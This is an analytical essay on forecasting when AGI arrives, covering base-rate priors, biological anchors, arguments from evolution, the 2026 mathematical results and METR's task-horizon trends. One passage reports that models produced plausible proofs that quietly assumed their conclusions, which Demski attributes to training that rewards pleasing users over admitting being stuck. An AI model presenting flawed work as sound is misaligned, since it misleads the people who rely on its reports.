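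An early starting date lowers the estimate much less when years with more technological progress count for more. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If an ancient year counts as much as a modern one, that start cuts the chance by 2036 to 0.2%. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, the millennia before 1956 count as only about 140 trials, and the chance with k = 300 is 3.1%.

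Davidson also calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. To move from 4.6% to a 50% chance by 2036, a forecaster needs further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 21. Three independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would provide a combined ratio of 27, so a short timeline is compatible with this prior. But nearly all the support for a short timeline has to come from evidence that the isolated forecaster doesn't have.

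### Which technologies are similar

The value of k matters more than any other input. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build | 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one, and at least 1/3000 | Most informative |
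| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median would make k about 76 and the chance of AGI in the next ten years 6.5%. But a list of successes omits projects like alchemy that never succeeded. His conservative reading allows for this by giving AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to k = 300, though the list doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

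His second reference class is a check on the whole method. A commenter on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or a large extension of the human lifespan. If each had a high chance of arriving soon, we should expect several transformative technologies per decade, more than have appeared in the past. Davidson uses this to cap the first-year chance, though he has little confidence in the exact figures.

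The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Transformative technologies are more relevant, but he counts only two past cases. This is the usual reference-class problem, in which requiring closer similarity leaves fewer cases. Davidson thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Raising k from 100 to 1000 lowers the estimated chance of AGI in the next ten years from 5.6% to 0.9%.

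Readers can check the arithmetic, and Davidson published a tool that lets them enter their own inputs. They can also look up how long past inventions took, how fast the number of AI papers has grown and what computing power used to cost. But no record shows whether AGI belongs with the inventions or the conjectures, whether to start counting in 1956 or 2000, or whether to count trials in years or computing power. Davidson suggested testing the method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Such a test could show whether people who choose reference classes this way make well-calibrated forecasts, although AGI could still be an exception. As Sarma and colleagues note, AGI forecasting has no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

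A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide rejected the framework itself, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, so the prior is useless. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real events, because the formula only spreads belief over the total effort required. He also simulated a process in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, its annual probabilities of AGI were within a factor of two of those from his formula, provided that both models gave AGI the same chance in the first century and that nobody knew how many steps remained. This answers the complaint about trials, but someone who sees no sensible way to choose k can still object.

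### What "outside view" means

Forecasts like Davidson's are often said to take the outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people used the phrase for at least eight different things. It originally meant reference-class forecasting, which has support from forecasting research. By 2021 it also covered extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to surveys, trusting a gut feeling about the prior, and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. Cotra's model of AI timelines appeared on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method.

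One reviewer replied that the distinction between outside and inside views had often improved their forecasts, and that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a term. Another reader kept the distinction because outside-view arguments rely on patterns and inside-view arguments rely on mechanisms. That difference is real, but naming the method is more useful to anyone checking a forecast, because a reader can examine Davidson's list of inventions but can do little with a statement that rapid progress seems unlikely on the outside view. When Erdil invoked Hofstadter's law against Kokotajlo in 2023, he was correcting for bias, and the law doesn't specify how large the correction should be.

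Kokotajlo praised Davidson's four classes as a proper use of the term "reference class". He also accepted Yudkowsky's point that a true reference class needs a large sample and an especially close resemblance to the case in hand, and that anything less is an analogy. By that standard, Davidson's class of transformative technologies is an analogy, because it has only two cases.

### Broad timelines

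If the evidence can't determine k, a forecaster might not commit to a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argued that most people should spread their probability over many years instead of having short or long timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. To hold a narrow range, a forecaster has to think it very unlikely that her equally well-informed peers see the matter more clearly. His second reason is that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo, for example, was known for short timelines. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

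Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. This is broad compared with how most people talk about timelines, but narrower than a base rate alone would give. A forecaster who knew only that k was 300 and that 70 years had passed without success would have an 80% interval from 41 years to about 3,300. So Ord's distribution already reflects a great deal of evidence about AI, and his humility is about how to interpret that evidence.

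Several replies concerned Ord's milestone, transformative AI, which he described as AI that could take over the world if misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* thought that these could happen years apart and needed separate distributions. Another answered that AI able to replace half the workforce would also speed up AI research so much that the rest would follow quickly. Ord conceded that his definition was vague, but said that with a precise milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on the last 1% and then still have to estimate when the effects that matter will come. That is a fair defence of using a vague definition for planning, but if the milestones are years apart, part of the width of his distribution comes from the wording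 of the question.

Other readers accepted the wide distribution but disagreed about how to act on it. One, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, thought most people should still focus on short timelines because their work would make more difference if AI arrived soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions that claim. Ord wanted governments to prepare more for an early arrival, and warned officials not to use uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date they like.

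His argument from disagreement works best when the experts have seen the same evidence. Then a reader who can't tell whose judgement is better has good reason to average their forecasts. But suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each makes a separate, independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each ends at 25%, so their average is also 25%. Someone who knew about both observations would multiply the odds by 9 and reach 50%. Averaging can also give too much weight to people who haven't seen an important report. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had heard one another's arguments in 2023, so averaging their forecasts was reasonable. Averaging is harder to justify when some forecasters have read a company's confidential records and others have not.

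## Theoretical and indirect arguments

Davidson's isolated forecaster counts AI researchers and computers but knows nothing about brains, while other forecasters start with brains because their existence shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Natural selection produced it without foresight, so it is reasonable to expect that engineers, who have some foresight, can produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds and bats showed was possible long before people flew.

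*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument from evolution. Its premises are that evolution produced human intelligence, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long. One defense of the second premise is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. Another is that evolution's success shows the problem isn't extremely difficult, so engineers will solve it by some method.

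Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so replaying a billion years in one year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for cruder and finer simulations, they gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century of progress would multiply speed by 10¹⁵, which reaches only the bottom of the range. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

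Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a writer on AI risk, expects that basically nothing would happen if someone tried to simulate evolution using shortcuts to save computation. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he suggests that the shortcuts might also remove whatever keeps evolution producing new things.

The claim that intelligence isn't extremely difficult to create requires evidence that evolution produced it without extraordinary luck, and the existence of people can't provide that evidence. The claim doesn't require an estimate of computation.

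### The selection effect

Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Our observation that it evolved on Earth is equally probable under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

This reasoning relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. A rival view adds the self-indication assumption, which is that a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would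 be there after heads but only 1% of people after tails, so under self-sampling alone the probability of heads is 100/101. If you add self-indication, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number then cancels that advantage, so the probability of heads is 50%.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, even before considering fossil evidence. It also implies that infinitely many observers like us certainly exist, if their existence had any positive prior probability. Someone who finds these conclusions too strong has to look in the biological record for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

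Abilities that evolved several times are evidence of this kind, because our existence required them to evolve only once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent long after their ancestors separated from ours. This is evidence against a nearly impassable barrier between simple nervous systems and complex learning. But the first nervous system could still have been a fluke, since all these animals inherited one. Octopus brains might also work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence.

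The timing of evolution provides more evidence. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. People appeared with about 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years left, or 80% of the way through. Among planets where all n steps happen in time, the share on which they happen at least as early as on Earth is therefore

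**0.8ⁿ**

This probability is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty, so a long series of hard steps is unlikely. But we can infer little from the timing about how hard each step was, because on planets where every step occurs, a step with an average waiting time of a trillion years takes about as long as one with an average of ten billion. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

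Evolution is evidence that AGI is possible and that some proposed obstacles to it are not real barriers. It should lower the probability that AGI never arrives, which Davidson put at 10%, but it hardly helps forecasters choose between 2030 and 2060. Even if intelligence evolves easily on a planet within a few hundred million years, engineers may still need a century to build it. To estimate a date, a forecaster has to connect biology to a quantity that grows at a known rate.

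### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Her main estimates start from the human brain, which she thought performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would be less efficient and need 10¹⁶. If it resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training is then

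**training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points**

Larger models need more data, and Cotra assumed that the number of data points grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. She was most uncertain about the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds of experience a model needs per data point to get feedback on whether it did well. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word but might take years when it runs a company. If training took 10¹⁴ data points, for example, it would require 10³¹ FLOP at ten seconds per data point and about 3 × 10³⁷ at a year per data point.

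She combined three versions of this estimate with three other anchors and gave each a weight. The table's genome figure assumes one data point per parameter.

| Anchor | Assumption | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A model needs about 1,000 times the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes is enough | 10³¹ | 20% |
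| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns over years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon | Feedback takes hours or days | Between the short and long horizons | 30% |
| Brain, long horizon | Feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
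| None of these | Training takes more than evolution did | Above 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The figure for evolution shows how rough these quantities are. Cotra assumed that animals' brains together performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as the brains of 10²¹ tiny worms, for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's range for roughly the same history is 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations. This range includes Cotra's total only because it spans thirteen orders of magnitude.

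Cotra set the weights by judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the computation in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough for transformative AI, but could see how someone else might say a third. She based one adjustment on evidence. AlphaStar, a system that plays a computer game, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷.

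To turn the requirement into dates, she projected the price of computation, how much companies would spend on training, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040.

### How the forecast has fared

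In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared these projections with what happened. The useful measure is effective computation, which counts both growth in computation and improvement in algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her central estimates of the computation needed were about a trillion times that of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Closing that gap would take 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

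She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Correcting that figure alone raises the total from 3.6 to 8.3. She had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component. Her main source was the ImageNet analysis that Davidson also used, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow test. Even the ImageNet rate, a halving every 16 months, is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so most of the shortfall came from relying on that one test. Later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

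Researchers still disagree about this number. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published an estimate of a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), where the computation needed to match an earlier model's capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. Progress in matching old models may be faster than progress at the frontier, but a forecaster who uses Cotra's method has to decide by how much.

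The anchors mattered less than the growth rates. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a thousandfold error in the computation required moves the forecast date by about five years, and at 10.7-fold growth by about three. Alexander reports that using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same answer as Cotra got from all the anchors.

He also thinks a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. That judgment is a comparison with other people's forecasts, but the expert panel of spring 2026 still gave a median of 2050 for its version of AGI. Nothing has yet refuted Cotra's distribution, which gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. The evidence has refuted one of her inputs, though, and later versions of her model show what difference that makes. In 2023, Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research and got a median of 2043. When John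 Crox put newer data into Davidson's version, the median became 2030.

### Whether biology constrains the date

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) rejected forecasting AGI by comparing computers with the brain. He argued that matching the brain's computation is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than matching its power consumption of about 20 watts, because brains and AI systems use computation in very different ways. The date depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these can be read off a graph. In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain, at 10¹³ operations per second, by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

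Cotra's estimate allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it treated them only as reducing the computation a known method needs, when AGI would probably come from a different method. If better knowledge only halved the computation needed every few years, he argued, the techniques of 2006 with about fifty times the computation should have matched the AI of 2021, and he thought it obvious that they couldn't. He also argued that estimates of the computation AGI requires will usually be too high, because they are based on the best method known today and people keep learning more about how to build AI.

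Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) but thought it missed the purpose of the calculation. He valued the method for bounding the date, as he also explained in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training a huge network by brute force would work, AGI should arrive by about the time somebody can afford to do it, and a better method would only bring the date forward.

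The bound holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design to stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something not too different from brute force would probably work. The models of 2026 are far beyond the level Yudkowsky imagined, which supports Karnofsky's view. But developers also changed how they train models, so Yudkowsky's exact prediction was never properly tested.

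Karnofsky defended the method as an upper bound, which gives nobody a reason to doubt an early date, and he said that people who expected AGI soon on other grounds needn't change their minds. Cotra, however, offered her distribution as a rough central estimate. She thought the possibility of unknown methods made it too late, and offset this with other considerations, which she admitted combining informally. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore applies more to her median of 2052 than to the upper bound. Her estimate turned out too pessimistic about the cost, as he predicted. But Alexander, writing in February 2026, attributed this to faster progress with the existing approach and saw no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had expected.

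The comparison with 20 watts also proves too much. Since 2020, AI has improved fairly regularly as developers have used more computation, so computation is plainly relevant. But we can't tell from this trend how much computation is enough, and Cotra had only the comparison with biology to estimate that.

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, the half-serious rule that AI forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which is where Cotra's report put it. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the rule closely, and that people who relied on the same report had median estimates ranging from 15 years or less to 40 years. He even thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would be impressively close if AGI arrived in the following few decades. It would be closer than the common view that AI could be ignored, but a single forecast can be nearly right even if the reasoning behind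 it is bad.

### Missing ideas

A forecaster can also argue directly about what AI lacks. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen debated Abram Demski, another researcher concerned with AI risk. Demski gave about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself without limit would arrive by 2029, and the dialogue also discusses a figure of 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by 2030. Two years earlier, he had put his median at around 2075.

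He reasons that general intelligence probably requires several important algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default. Evolution found them through an immense search, and there is no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. Someone who doesn't know how many are missing should therefore spread her probability over many decades. He takes the same evolutionary history that encouraged Moravec as a sign of how much searching the problem needed.

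Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrives at it herself, even if others had it before. A child works out what chairs are before learning the word, but he thinks a language model gets the concept mostly from people's writing. Writing also leaves out most of the false starts that led to a discovery, so the model's training text contains the results of original thinking but little of the process.

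Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. He dropped this argument when Benson-Tilsen pointed out that AI learns mainly from data produced by humans. He then argued that developers had already raised the limit set by human data twice. A model that imitates text can at best match what people can write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with automatically checked answers raises it further. He expected more changes of this kind, which might lead to what one participant called the deductive closure of human knowledge, everything that follows from some combination of what people already know.

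They also disagreed about how to interpret experiments. Demski had changed his mind partly because of the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, using about as much text as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 was much worse than a person, so the result didn't show that AI could learn as efficiently as people.

A listener suggested that whenever developers fixed one shortcoming, another would appear. Demski answered that they could keep trying, because they would lose only time and money if an attempt to build a more capable AI failed. He also thought that AI that wasn't very creative could still speed up research by giving researchers more time to think. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would even double the rate of progress towards AGI, because most people never have an idea of the required kind. He also thought the companies were working on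 the wrong problem, so even working three times faster would make little difference.

His argument is a good reason to reject a confident forecast when nobody can explain the confidence, but a weaker reason to put the chance below 4%. Someone who had never seen an AI system and used Davidson's formula with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 would estimate about a 1.3% chance of AGI within five years. A forecast of no more than 4% therefore implies that everything AI has learned to do is fairly weak evidence that AGI is near.

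### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2025, Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI did badly on novel problems. When Demski asked models to prove new theorems, they produced plausible arguments that usually assumed the conclusion at some step. Newer versions still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot. He suspected that the cause was training, which rewards a model for giving people what they ask for and not for admitting that it is stuck. Benson-Tilsen took the weakness as a sign that essential ideas were missing.

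AI now regularly proves new theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three of them, which shared a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The next day OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026).

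These results refute the premise that AI can't solve novel problems, at least in mathematics. They would also refute the claim about originary ideas if any of the proofs contained a new idea, because Benson-Tilsen defines any novel idea as originary. He could reply that the proofs only recombine concepts that mathematicians already had. Even then, recombination would have settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades, so a sceptic could no longer treat it as a minor ability. The proofs are public, so mathematicians can check them for new ideas.

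Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen wrote that language models excel at tasks that are quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples. Open problems have no published solutions, so examples of the answer can't explain these successes. However, a computer can check a proof, but not whether a new research programme in biology is worth ten years' work. Zvi Mowshowitz also reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The failures don't make the proofs less valid, but they matter for judging how reliably AI could do original research.

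### Putting the arguments into a calculation

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that ideas essential to AGI are missing. She gives AGI by 2030 a 4% chance if ideas are missing and a 50% chance if they aren't, for an overall forecast of 27%. She also thinks mathematical results like those of 2026 had a 5% chance of appearing by now if ideas are missing and a 40% chance if they aren't. After seeing the results, she lowers her probability that ideas are missing to 11% and raises her forecast for AGI by 2030 to 45%. A second forecaster starts with the same numbers but thinks the results had a 30% chance of appearing even if ideas are missing, because proofs are easy to train on. Her forecast rises only to 30%.

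The second forecaster is making what Benson-Tilsen calls the "missing update". When AI does something that seemed to require general intelligence, he says, people should also conclude that the task required less of it than they thought. This justifies a smaller likelihood ratio, but not a ratio of 1 for someone who had counted AI's failures as evidence. If failure at novel proofs made it more probable that ideas were missing, success must make it less probable. A sceptic who explains away each success afterwards, without having said which successes would count, has a hypothesis that no result can test.

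Cotra's anchors enter the calculation earlier, as a prior over how much computation transformative AI requires. She updated that prior to account for AlphaStar, and forecasters should keep updating it as companies train larger models. Each larger model that falls short of transformative AI rules out some of the lowest estimates, while the growth in computation brings the remaining ones closer. A forecaster who forgets to rule out those low estimates will expect AGI too soon. Treating Moravec's argument and Cotra's as independent will also make a forecaster too confident, because both use the brain as their standard of comparison.

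Outsiders can check parts of these arguments, although nobody can rerun evolution to replicate them. Cotra published her spreadsheets and code, so Crox and others could find the incorrect number. Demski thinks spending on computation can't keep growing at its current rate after 2030, so he expects the annual chance of AGI to drop sharply if it hasn't arrived by then. That commits him to revising his view within a few years. The argument that AI is missing ideas is harder to test, because Benson-Tilsen can't list them. But he could say in advance what would show that AI has them. If mathematicians began organising their work around concepts that AI had introduced, it would be hard to maintain that AI only borrows its concepts from people.

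## Extrapolating measured trends

The measured trend that forecasters cite most comes from the group METR. It tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind *AI 2027* called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and the team's simulation models build on it.

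### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each of them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

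**log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t**

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its 80% horizon was about one hour, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd). Its odds of success therefore fell from 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks to even on 12-hour tasks, or by about a third with each doubling of task length.

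A horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and an AI usually completes a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The curve also hides large differences in performance on tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

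### The trend and its revisions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling time on each set of tasks. For the earliest models, both columns use the original estimates.

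| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The measured horizon has grown faster in recent years on either set of tasks. But the revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs.

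METR's horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a newer but less direct figure, converted from another index of AI ability, which put the best model as of 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours with 80% success.

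Forecasts of this trend have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) said he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, somewhat above what the long-run trend implied. By early March she thought this was much too conservative. Extrapolating the long-run trend would have worked well in 2025, but it would have been less accurate than Cotra's forecast in 2026.

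Outsiders have also refitted METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where few people succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would barely affect the doubling time because it would raise or lower every model's horizon together.

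An error that grows with task length would affect the estimated doubling time. For instance, if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, their faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the straight line in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine the shape instead, and their curve predicted results better than METR's line did on tasks excluded from the fit. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from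 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they warn that there is no reason to expect the line to stay straight beyond the longest task METR has tried, which takes about 30 hours.

### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times a 16-hour horizon. Seven doublings multiply a horizon by 128, so AI would reach a working-year horizon about 28 months after March 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 49 months after if it doubles every seven. The table repeats the calculation for other targets and for the fastest of METR's estimates.

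| Target at 50% success | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

The doubling time matters more than the uncertainty about the starting point. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 8.5 hours delays the working-year horizon by about four months, and starting from 55 hours brings it forward by about seven. Requiring 80% success has a larger effect than changing the starting point. If the gap between the two horizons stays as wide as it was for Opus 4.6, this requirement adds about 14 months at the four-month pace and 25 at the seven-month pace.

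The pace could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that the recent speed came from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the developer rewards success. Once that training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, companies can't keep multiplying it so quickly, and the post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the horizon doubles every four months until March 2027 and every seven months after that, it reaches a working year in about July 2029, a year later than if it kept doubling every four months. A slowdown would not undo the gains already made, so even a forecaster who expects one should move her dates earlier to account for the fast years.

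### Whether progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, provides a check on METR's trend. It combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, using item-response theory, which is also used in school exams. This method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can include many kinds of benchmark because it is not tied to how long tasks take humans, but that this makes it harder to interpret.

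Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so the paper judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, compared its predictions with the results of the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

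Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described them best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The second line began with a jump and rose two to three times as steeply. On METR's scale, a steeper straight line means a shorter but constant doubling time, so the test supports using a doubling time of about four months instead of seven. It gives weaker support to forecasts in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, though several curves of that kind predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

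WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that had not accelerated. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained them for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they amount to less than three independent confirmations.

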